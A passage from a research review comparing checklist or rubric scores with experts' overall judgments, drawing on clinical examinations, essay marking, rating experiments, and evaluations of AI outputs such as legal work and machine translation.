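| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

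Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both. The experts helped by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little. Weights matter less than one might expect because different weighted sums of the same items tend to give similar results. If two items are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice and a score that counts the second twice still correlate at 0.80.

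The ellipses experiment tests a common objection, that experts combine facts in ways no simple sum can match. The true value came from multiplying pairs of features, yet an equally weighted sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with it. A sum is a good approximation as long as more of any one feature always raises the true value or always lowers it.

Dawes knew of one published case in which models of judges did not outperform the judges themselves. In a 1976 study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their models classified 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, which had very uneven distributions, and 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The original result had depended on how the ratios were scaled before they were added up. The officers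 would also have done better, on average, by ranking the firms on the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, which classified 80% correctly.

Dawes thought the clearest evidence that experts are better at identifying relevant features than at combining them was a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the coded features predicted survival. The comparison favours the formula somewhat, because researchers fitted it to survival times, while the doctors were rating severity. Still, the doctors had recorded useful information that their severity ratings did not reflect.

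### How much valid judgment a formula drops

The lens model equation separates what a formula gains through consistency from what it loses by leaving out the judge's other knowledge. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected its components from 259 experimental settings in 78 papers. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for people's judgments and 0.64 for models of those judgments. The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings, so its averages may differ slightly.

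The judges' consistency averaged 0.80, so by the equation, inconsistency took about 0.13 off the 0.64 that their models achieved. Valid judgment outside the model (C) averaged only 0.05 and added back about 0.02. (These figures don't add up to 0.55 because the equation does not hold exactly for averages.) For the typical judge in these experiments, then, the formula's consistency added several times more than leaving out that other judgment took away.

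The balance is quite different for experts, whose C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. With the experts' averages for the other components, a formula would gain about 0.09 from consistency and lose about 0.06 by leaving out what C measures. If C were above about 0.23, the experts would do better than their models. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that modelling judges helped less when the judges had more expertise. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference, so its effect is unsettled.

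C is probably higher for someone reading a chatbot's whole answer than these averages suggest. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that C was zero in the many papers that did not report it. C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the facts themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Letting a formula take over therefore loses little accuracy when a person sees only the ticks on a checklist and not the answer itself.

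### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting experts overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. If we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but when one occurs, it determines whether the professor goes. The hundredfold overdose in the paracetamol reply is the same kind of rare fact, and it should also override the formula.

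People make too many exceptions when they can override a formula. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and those who did so more often ended up with worse hires on average. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2009) found that, in the few studies that allowed a comparison, risk scores predicted reoffending less well after professionals had adjusted them.

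People can also be right to override a formula. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families and seem to have used it to notice that something was wrong.

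These results suggest judging an override by the reason for it. If a rater overrules the checklist because the dose in an answer is lethal, someone else can check that reason. But a rater who just feels that the answer deserves a 3 may be adding back the random error that the formula removed. Developers could ask for a specific reason with every override and see whether a second expert, who hasn't seen the checklist score, agrees with it. Reasons that recur can become new checklist items.

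Visible mistakes can also lead people to abandon a formula that is still the better option. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because the formula made obvious errors. As far as Dawes knew, no clinician had done better than it. The hospital had no matching record of its clinicians' errors.

### Scoring the whole after the parts

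Another option is to let experts give an overall score, but only after they have scored the parts. Daniel Kahneman tried this in the 1950s as a psychologist in the Israeli army. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit and predicting how well the recruit would do in combat units, with very poor results. Kahneman, who had read Meehl, gave them factual questions about recruits' civilian lives and told them to score six traits separately. When the interviewers objected that this turned them into robots, he let them finish by imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

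The army later compared the scores with commanding officers' ratings. In an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, Kahneman recalled correlations of nearly 0.30, up from about 0.10 under the old method, and wrote that the final overall score was by far the most predictive of the interviewers' ratings. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that this score did just as well as the sum of the six trait scores. The two accounts are compatible if the first compares the overall score with each trait score separately. Neither supports the claim that intuition did better than a formula using all six.

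Both accounts are also recollections from about half a century later. The new interview changed the questions as well as the scoring, so the improvement over the old method can't be credited to the delayed overall score. The story does support keeping both scores. Kahneman settled on a formula that combined them, giving the interviewer's intuitive overall score the same weight as the six traits together. If each of the two correlated at 0.30 with performance and they correlated at 0.70 with each other, their average would correlate at about 0.33 with performance, because each contains something valid that the other lacks.

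A score given after the checklist, however, should not be the standard for testing the checklist, because working through the items may have changed the rater's mind. Dawes describes studies that predicted how happy couples were from how often they made love minus how often they argued. The correlation with the partners' own happiness ratings was 0.40 in an Oregon study and 0.81 in a Texas study. Dawes suspected that the Texas correlation was higher because those couples rated their happiness after they had spent time recording both activities. One of them decided to get a divorce after noticing that the arguments were more frequent.

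### When there is no outcome to fit

Researchers tested nearly all the formulas described so far against something outside the rating process, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a supervisor's later opinion. Most AI rubrics are never tested this way. The people who write them choose the items and weights, and the resulting score is then used as the measure of quality.

The lack of fitted weights is the smaller problem. Dawes's results suggest that equal weights are usually good enough, and that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per item before they do better. A HealthBench rubric has about 11 items and applies to one conversation, so fitting its weights would take roughly 165 to 220 answers to that conversation, each with an independent measure of quality, and nobody is likely to collect them. Camerer argued in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) that a model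 fitted to a judge's verdicts predicts slightly better than the judge under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use the method without outcome data. A developer could have clinicians rate whole answers and fit the rubric's weights to those ratings. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that such models helped more when the outcome was objective than when it was subjective or a test score, so they may help less with AI answers, whose quality is often subjective.

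Choosing the items is a bigger problem, because every formula in Dawes's table already had useful items pointing in the right direction. A study of police ammunition shows how people can choose items without an outcome to check them against. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and critics said the proposed one would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had policymakers name the qualities that mattered, asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each one, and gave the qualities equal weight. The formula selected a bullet that the experts had rated better than the existing one on both stopping power and risk of injury, and all sides accepted it. This process is close to how a good AI rubric works. But the parties' agreement did not show that the ratings predicted what would happen in a shooting, or that the policymakers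 had named every quality that mattered.

Whether an item counts for or against an answer can also depend on the other items. Clear, confident writing makes a correct answer about paracetamol more useful, but it makes one that recommends a lethal dose more dangerous, because the reader is more likely to follow it. Dawes's argument for adding up items requires each item to count in the same direction regardless of the others. If an answer recommends an overdose, adding points for clarity moves its score in the wrong direction, and changing the size of the weight doesn't fix that unless the formula checks the dose first.

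Correlation, the usual measure of success, may also be the wrong measure for safety. Dawes defended it by arguing that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set, such as the strongest applicants, which requires only a good ranking. That argument holds when a developer chooses the better of two chatbot answers, but it is weaker when someone has to decide whether an answer is safe to show to a patient. If 3 answers in 1,000 contain a lethal dose, a formula could pass all three and still have a higher overall correlation than any expert, because it ranks the other 997 better.

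## Clinical examinations, essay marking and rating experiments: what checklists miss

A formula can add up only what the checklist items record. For decades, medical examiners have scored the same performances both item by item and as a whole. Comparing the two scores helps show how much experts notice that the items leave out.

### Examining doctors at timed stations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates rotate through timed stations and carry out one clinical task at each, such as asking a patient about chest pain. The patient is often an actor who has learned a script, so that every candidate meets the same case. An examiner ticks off steps on a checklist written for that station and may also give an overall rating, called a global rating. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) describes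 an OSCE in Rwanda that gave final-year medical students 12 minutes at each of 15 stations.

Researchers rarely know how well each candidate goes on to treat patients, so they need another standard for judging which score is more valid. Many use a known-groups design, in which they test people at different stages of training and assume that a valid score should rise with expertise. Cohen, Reznick and colleagues define one kind of validity in *Reliability and validity of the objective structured clinical examination* as how well an examination distinguishes between levels of training.

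Training level is an independent standard, since nobody used the checklist to decide who was a third-year resident. But it is crude, because some third-years are better than some fifth-years. A score can also separate the groups for reasons other than skill. An examiner who recognises a senior colleague, or notices that a candidate looks older, may give a generous overall rating, which makes the rating look more valid than it is.

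The best-known result of this kind is from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which compared 14 clerks (medical students on clinical placements), 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients, for 15 minutes each. The family physicians got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

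The usual explanation is that experts skip routine steps. A student who doesn't know what is wrong asks about everything and earns a mark for each question on the checklist. An experienced doctor may suspect depression within two minutes, ask only the few questions that would confirm it or rule it out, and lose marks for the questions they skipped.

The interviews give this explanation some support. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues coded every utterance on the videotapes. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the family physicians said. Much of the rest was empathy, information for the patient and summaries of what the patient had said, none of which earns marks on a checklist that only counts questions. However, the differences between the groups were subtle, and only the pattern of summaries differed significantly.

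Another possible explanation is that experienced doctors may have stopped asking questions they should ask. If a doctor doesn't ask a depressed patient about suicide, the doctor should lose a mark, and an examiner who overlooks the omission because the doctor has an easy manner is wrong. The known-groups design can't separate these explanations, because it is based on the assumption that the more experienced group performs better. Someone would have to judge which of the skipped items mattered for that patient.

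Wood and Pugh (2019) doubted that the finding applied widely. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had overall ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13, the two rose equally. They concluded that checklists can capture increasing expertise, and that examiners should choose between the two scores based on the examination's purpose.

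However, their most senior candidates were still in training, while the family physicians in the earlier study were already in practice. If doctors start skipping steps only after some years of practice, a study of residents would not detect it. But the earlier result is based on 42 people and two psychiatric interviews. It shows that a checklist can penalise expertise, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

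### How much an overall rating adds

A surgical study gives a better idea of how much information from overall judgments checklists lose. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, in their first to sixth years, at eight stations where the residents operated on models. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating. Reliability, measured as the consistency of residents' scores across stations, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for overall ratings given after a checklist and 0.85 for overall ratings given alone.

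Checklist scores explained 58.4% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' overall ratings raised this to 71.1%. Regehr and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, which are a better standard than seniority.

Most of the extra 12.7 points could come from reduced noise rather than from valid information the checklist missed, because combining two scores cancels some of their random error. Suppose the overall rating measured exactly what the checklist measured, only more reliably. By the attenuation formula, a checklist with no random error would have explained 58.4 ÷ 0.79, or about 74%, of the variance. The best combination of the two scores would have a reliability of about 0.92, so it would explain about 68%. On this assumption, noise reduction accounts for about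 three quarters of the gain. The remaining 3 points could reflect something the items missed, but with only 53 residents, they could easily be chance.

The calculation probably overestimates how much of the gain comes from noise reduction. It assumes that the two scores have independent errors, but the same surgeon gave both after watching the same operation. If the scores share some errors, combining them cancels less noise. Even so, a rise in explained variance doesn't by itself prove that a checklist missed something.

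Having a second surgeon at each station also made it possible to test whether scoring the parts first improves an overall score, as it seemed to for Kahneman's army interviewers. Surgeons who had just completed a checklist gave overall ratings that were no more valid, and not significantly more reliable, than those of surgeons who hadn't. Surgeons may already know what to look for, so this result may not apply to raters with less expertise.

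Other small surgical studies suggest the same. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, a preliminary study of 20 residents, overall ratings distinguished three levels of training, but checklists did not. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* compared experts with novices on a model for practising breast reconstruction. The experts scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on the broad rating scale and about 0.5 higher on the checklist, though neither difference was statistically significant.

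Checklists may miss differences in skill partly because their items are yes-or-no. A resident who ties a knot smoothly and one who succeeds on the third try get the same tick for "ties the knot". *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, used a checklist with five-point items. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable.

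### Nearly the same score, often from the same rater

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies in which examiners used both methods on simulated clinical tasks, mostly technical ones such as surgery and endoscopy. The two methods usually distinguished levels of training about equally well. When they differed, the overall rating typically did better.

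The global scales had an average of six items and the checklists 19, so many of the "overall" scores also combined separate ratings, using a few broad items instead of many narrow ones. The review's conclusions held when Ilgen and colleagues excluded the global scales that had only one item.

| Average reliability | Checklists | Global scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
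| Between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Raters agreed about equally well with checklists and global scales, so checklists had no real advantage on the measure people most often use to defend them. Global scales were more consistent across stations, but that may not make them better, because examiners usually had the same global scale at every station and a new checklist for each. The consistency may also reflect an error that examiners share, such as giving a confident candidate too much credit.

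A large study of a medical licensing examination suggests that examiners using rating scales may give higher marks for medical skill to candidates whose manner they like. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, covers 1,587 candidates and two cases, depression and delirium. One physician completed a checklist and another a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate treated the patient as a person. The rating scales were much more internally consistent than the checklists (0.87 and 0.79, against 0.55 and 0.64). But even after correction for random error, the rating scales correlated most strongly with the ratings of how candidates treated patients. The thesis concludes that the scales may not have measured the intended part of clinical expertise.

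Across 16 of the studies in Ilgen and colleagues' review, checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76. Correcting for disagreement between raters gives a true-score correlation of about 0.96, which would mean that the two measure almost the same thing. That figure is probably too high, because in 39 of the review's 45 studies the same person gave both scores, so a rater who misjudged a trainee could make the same mistake on both forms.

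The Rwandan study has the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between 36 students' total checklist scores and their total global ratings, but each examiner filled in the checklist and then gave the rating. Totals over 15 stations also hide a lot of disagreement. The correlation at single stations ranged from 0.28 to 0.87, and it couldn't be calculated at two stations because the examiners gave every student a global pass.

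Ibrahim and colleagues argue that global ratings discriminated better, because examiners failed students on six of 540 occasions while no student fell below the checklist pass mark of 64.4% at any station. The checklist result is hard to reconcile with their own figures. At one station the average checklist score was 76.0% with a standard deviation of 13.6, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the students would have been below the pass mark. No one checked whether the six failures were deserved, either. An examiner who fails a student with a good checklist score may have seen something dangerous that no item covered, or may have been too harsh.

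*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014) compared global ratings and checklist scores with an outside standard, a written knowledge test. Global ratings correlated with the test at 0.27 and checklist scores at 0.14. The checklist's low correlation could be due to its poor reliability rather than to missing content, and with 142 results the difference between the two correlations could be chance.

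### Essays and the qualities nobody listed

Research on essay marking has concentrated on reliability. *The use of scoring rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007), a review of 75 studies, found that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when they list separate qualities to score, apply to a specific topic and come with sample answers or training for markers. It did not find that rubrics alone make judgments valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) likewise found that markers with a rubric tend to interpret students' work similarly, and called for more attention to validity.

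Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, gives the fullest account of what a rubric can miss. In open-ended work, such as an essay or a design, very different pieces can be equally good. Sadler argues that scoring such work in parts would often produce a different grade from scoring it as a whole, even if nobody made any marking errors.

Any usable checklist covers only a small sample of what could matter. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while Sadler collected more than 50 from existing lists and there were still others. The omissions may do no harm for most essays, but occasionally a marker finds an essay exceptional because of a quality that isn't on the list. The rules require the marker to ignore it, since students were told in advance what would count. Some of these qualities are also hard to put into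 words, so a longer list would not necessarily include them.

Sadler also notes that items can depend on one another, as the value of clear writing in the paracetamol reply depends on the dose it gives. Six items form 15 pairs, and a rubric that scores each item separately does not account for dependence within any of them. An essay that barely addresses the question can still earn marks for presentation and technique, which Sadler considers irrelevant then.

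Experienced markers often notice that the total doesn't match their own view of an essay. According to Sadler, they commonly adjust the item scores until the total gives the grade they think is right. This makes it harder to compare itemised marking with overall marking, because the item scores may have been chosen to fit an overall judgement. It would also help explain why scores from the two methods correlate so highly when one person gives both.

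Sadler acknowledges that overall marking has faults. Markers get tired, drift towards leniency or severity, judge an average essay harshly after a run of excellent ones, and let what they know of a student affect the grade. Sadler expects at least some of these faults to affect item scores too.

The evidence for this is thin. Sadler drew on conversations with academics and published work about judgment, but did not measure how often grades would change. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, reviewed 27 publications that criticise rubrics and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. The review weakens the case that rubrics often go wrong, but it doesn't show that their lists of criteria are complete.

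Sadler also acknowledges that an essay has no external standard of quality, so when the two grades differ, nobody can prove that the overall one is right. But Sadler proposes a demanding test for any particular list. People try to find or create work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every item, and work that does well on every item but is clearly not good. The list is sufficient only if they can do neither. Farrow and colleagues in effect ran the second half of this test by planting clinical errors in AI answers, and the rubrics often failed.

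### Experiments with known correct scores

Laboratory experiments can supply the standard that essays lack. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), for example, actors performed two jobs on videotape, following scripts that set how well they should perform on each dimension. The researcher could then compare the scores raters gave the tapes with the intended scores.

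*Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (Jako and Murphy, 1990) provides the most direct evidence in favour of splitting judgments. Raters judged videotaped lectures at three levels of decomposition, and breaking the judgment into simpler ones increased both accuracy and agreement between raters. Asking raters to estimate how often the lecturer did various things, instead of using an ordinary rating scale, improved neither.

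This shows that decomposition can make ratings more accurate as well as more consistent. But experiments of this type tend to favour decomposition, because the scores they treat as correct can leave out qualities that matter. If those scores cover only clarity and organisation, a rater who marks a lecture down for a false central claim counts as inaccurate.

Rating smaller parts of a performance is not always more accurate either. In an experiment at Michigan State University, Heneman found that people rated broad traits more accurately than specific behaviours, though Heneman had expected the opposite. Heneman suggested that people may remember someone's performance as impressions of traits, and have to work backwards to answer questions about particular acts. This matters less for a chatbot's short reply, which a rater can reread on the screen, than for a long session with an AI agent.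 Heneman called the conclusion tentative.

Other experiments measured only consistency. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to let reviewers score grant proposals in parts, because nobody had compared this with overall scoring on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. At conference talks, some people gave one overall rating and others rated five qualities separately. The separate ratings produced higher agreement among raters in four of six sessions, and the difference was significant in three. For posters, the advantage was not significant.

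These results may show only that a total of five scores is steadier than a single score. Nobody knew which talks were really the best, so the study can't show whether the five qualities were the right ones.

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, asked people to evaluate colleges on four known features. Totals of separate ratings followed the features more closely than overall ratings did, which in the lens model is a gain in consistency. The totals also better matched people's own choices between pairs of colleges when there were 10 colleges to judge, but not when there were 60. People still preferred giving overall ratings, and the researchers suspected this was partly because overall ratings make it easier to slip in considerations that shouldn't count. A checklist may therefore exclude prejudice as well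 as insight.

Training can also make ratings look better while making them less accurate. Bernardin and Pence, in *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), studied training that warned raters against common errors, including leniency and halo, the tendency to let a general impression influence every score. The trained raters showed less of both errors but were less accurate than untrained raters. They seem to have learned to give lower scores and to make the scores for different qualities differ, regardless of the performance. But real qualities often go together, and a well-organised lecturer is usually clearer too. A developer who tells raters to judge every item independently might produce the same effect, so weaker correlations between items don't show that the instruction worked.

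Raters usually get training along with a rubric, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. According to *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, changing the rating scale had done little to improve ratings in many earlier comparisons. In the paper's own experiment, raters agreed more when their training matched the format they used.

### Where items work and where experts do better

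Checklist items work best when someone can list in advance everything that matters. Sadler exempts such cases from the argument against rubrics. For example, if students must design a method for solving a class of problems, a marker can test whether it works, how efficient it is and how it handles difficult cases, and there may be nothing else to judge. The same is true of some AI outputs, such as a program that must pass a set of tests or an answer that must contain four particular facts.

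The surgical studies suggest that checklists have a limit even for procedures, which seem well suited to them. A checklist can establish whether a trainee washed their hands, checked the patient's identity and counted the instruments. That is most of what an examiner needs to know about a beginner, who may forget any of these steps. Once everyone completes the steps, trainees differ only in how well they do them, and the surgeons' overall ratings measured those differences better. By the same reasoning, a checklist may distinguish well between weak AI models but stop being informative as models improve and start to satisfy every item.

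The kind of task does not reliably predict, on its own, how closely checklist scores match global ratings. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two scores at 20 OSCE stations for medical students in Saudi Arabia. At the history-taking stations, the two scores shared between 40% and 85% of their variance. The individual case or checklist must also matter, or the examiner must, since different examiners worked at different stations.

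Overall ratings seem more valid than checklists when good work can take many forms or when skipping a step may be a sign of skill. But they depend on what the rater knows. The studies that favour them mostly used surgeons and other physicians, who could notice things the checklist items didn't cover. The untrained rater in the paracetamol example had no such knowledge for a checklist to leave out, and Ilgen and colleagues regard checklists as especially useful to raters who don't know the task well.

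A checklist that replaces expert judgment still depends on it, because someone has to write the items. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write OSCE checklists often disagree about what to include and how much to weight each item, particularly for physical examinations, where they learned different traditions.

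## Direct comparisons of checklists and overall judgments on AI outputs

Few experiments have had the same experts judge AI outputs both with a rubric and as a whole. The most direct one, *JudgmentBench* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), used lawyers, and its main result strongly favours overall judgment. But the lawyers may have partly been rewarding length, and the two methods differed in other ways besides whether the lawyers judged the work in parts.

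### Lawyers scoring and choosing

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They judged AI-written work on 30 tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase or answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. The tasks came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task, and other experts had reviewed the rubrics. The rubrics also included deductions for faults such as invented material.

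The researchers needed a standard that depended on neither method, so they built differences in quality into the outputs. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 do every task at three levels, telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. The lawyers scored all three outputs with the rubric on half of their tasks, and chose the better output in each pair on the other half. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

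| Measure | Choices between pairs | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that favoured the higher level (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks much wider in the correlations than in the percentages because the correlations pool about 17 judgments for each comparison. If 17 people each have a 67% chance of choosing correctly and judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Of the 90 pairs of levels to put in order across the 30 tasks, the pooled choices got 82 right and the pooled rubric scores got 51, which is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages are more relevant for a developer who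 plans to have one lawyer judge each output. Adding more lawyers would not necessarily have made the pooled rubric scores more accurate, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer.

The item scores help explain why the rubrics did so badly. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels item by item, both outputs earned the same points about three quarters of the time. When the scores differed, the higher-level output did better only slightly more often. The excellent output earned more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Total scores varied widely, so the ties didn't occur because every output satisfied nearly every item. In five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, 80% of the items related to the six dimensions, but most of those were about completeness, so a lawyer who noticed that one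 answer showed better judgment may have had no item on which to record it.

When more than one lawyer scored the same output with a rubric, their agreement was still 0.442, which the researchers call moderate. Some of that agreement may only reflect differences between tasks, since some rubrics are easier to satisfy than others. But if the intended order is right, the rubrics resemble Checklist B, whose raters agreed on something other than quality.

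### Was the longer answer really better?

The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer answer would have done far better on this test than the lawyers.

To find out how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more choices. Each lawyer saw an excellent output from a pair they had judged before, alongside a new version of the weaker output. The original weaker output had been shorter than the excellent one, and the new version was longer by about the same amount. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time, but they preferred it only 43.7% of the time when the weaker output was longer.

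The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q), assuming that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it:

- before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 points and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. With length balanced, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent output about 57% of the time, which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But the two figures come from different samples, and the 57% has a 95% interval of about 51% to 63%. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

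The 66% is not a measure of bias, because a longer legal analysis may be better if it covers more exceptions, and making the weaker answers longer may have improved them. But if much of the extra length was padding, the standard partly rewards length, so it would overrate the lawyers' choices, which favoured longer answers, and underrate the rubrics, which did not.

The quality levels also depend on the prompt that created them. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic, but no expert confirmed that each "excellent" output was better than its "good" counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent output over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. The researchers rejected other methods that produced clearer differences, with agreement of up to 90%, because the choices might have become too easy.

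The lawyers' experience gives another reason to doubt that the higher-level outputs were better. Lawyers with up to seven years in practice preferred the higher-level output about three quarters of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so only 56% of the time. If those outputs were better, the most experienced lawyers should have been at least as good at recognising them. The difference could be chance, because the most senior group had only seven lawyers. It could also mean that senior lawyers are less impressed by long answers.

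Even if the standard is sound, the experiment can't show whether the rubrics did worse because they split the judgment into parts. The rubric group scored parts of each output on an absolute scale, while the other group compared whole outputs. To separate these two differences, the researchers would also have needed lawyers who gave each output one overall score and lawyers who compared two outputs item by item. The results support choosing between outputs over scoring them with these rubrics when the aim is to rank similar outputs, but they don't show that an overall score out of ten would have beaten the rubrics.

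### Translators who mark errors

The most favourable evidence for decomposed ratings of AI outputs comes from machine translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators highlight each error in a translation, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and mark how severe it is. A formula then adds up the penalties. Unlike a usual checklist, which has a fixed list of questions, MQM lets annotators record anything wrong and file it under "other" if necessary, so it is less likely to leave out a serious fault.

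Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators apply MQM to entries from WMT, an annual translation competition, and to human translations of the same texts. WMT had already collected overall scores from 0 to 100, from crowd workers for translations into English and from a mix of researchers and translators for translations into German. The two methods ranked the translations very differently. One human translation into German, which linguists had reworded to be less literal, came last of ten on WMT's standardised scores but third with MQM, ahead of every machine translation.

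The error marking may not be the reason for this. The researchers also had a separate group of professionals and a group of crowd workers give each passage one overall score from 0 to 6. The published rankings let us calculate how closely each group's order matched the MQM order.

| Overall scores from | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 0.99 | 1.00 |
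| Crowd workers | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WMT's raters | 0.43 | −0.05 |

Professionals who gave only an overall score produced almost the same ranking of the translations as MQM, so the new ranking seems to come much more from expertise than from structure. The professionals also rated every passage three times while the crowd workers rated it once, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The crowd workers didn't mark errors, so the study can't show whether MQM would have helped less knowledgeable raters, who should benefit most from a checklist.

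For individual passages, the professionals' overall scores matched MQM much less closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. MQM may be more accurate at that level, but the study has no third standard to confirm this, because Freitag and colleagues treated MQM itself as the standard. They also argue that MQM is better at separating systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese-to-English systems that were 0.04 apart on the professionals' overall scale, and their table shows a gap of 0.29 on MQM. But MQM has a much wider scale. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gap is about 9% on the overall scale and 12% on MQM, so MQM's advantage is small.

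Later studies have also mostly found that the two methods produce similar rankings. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional annotators assessed literary translations in seven language directions, using both MQM and an overall score from 0 to 100. Both scores favoured the same method of revising translations for all four AI models. Each annotator gave both scores, though, so their general impression of a translation could have influenced which errors they marked.

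MQM appears to raise agreement between raters. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between MQM raters of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, significantly better than with overall scales. Marking errors consistently is still hard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators had particular trouble with fine-grained errors and with languages that have little training data. For some languages and subjects, AI annotators agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. The paper warns against concluding that AI can replace human annotators, because the humans' own reliability was weak.

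One translation experiment comes close to separating the two changes that the legal study combined. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged translations in three ways: marking errors in one at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, so differences in expertise can't explain the results. The figures show agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

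| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better one, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

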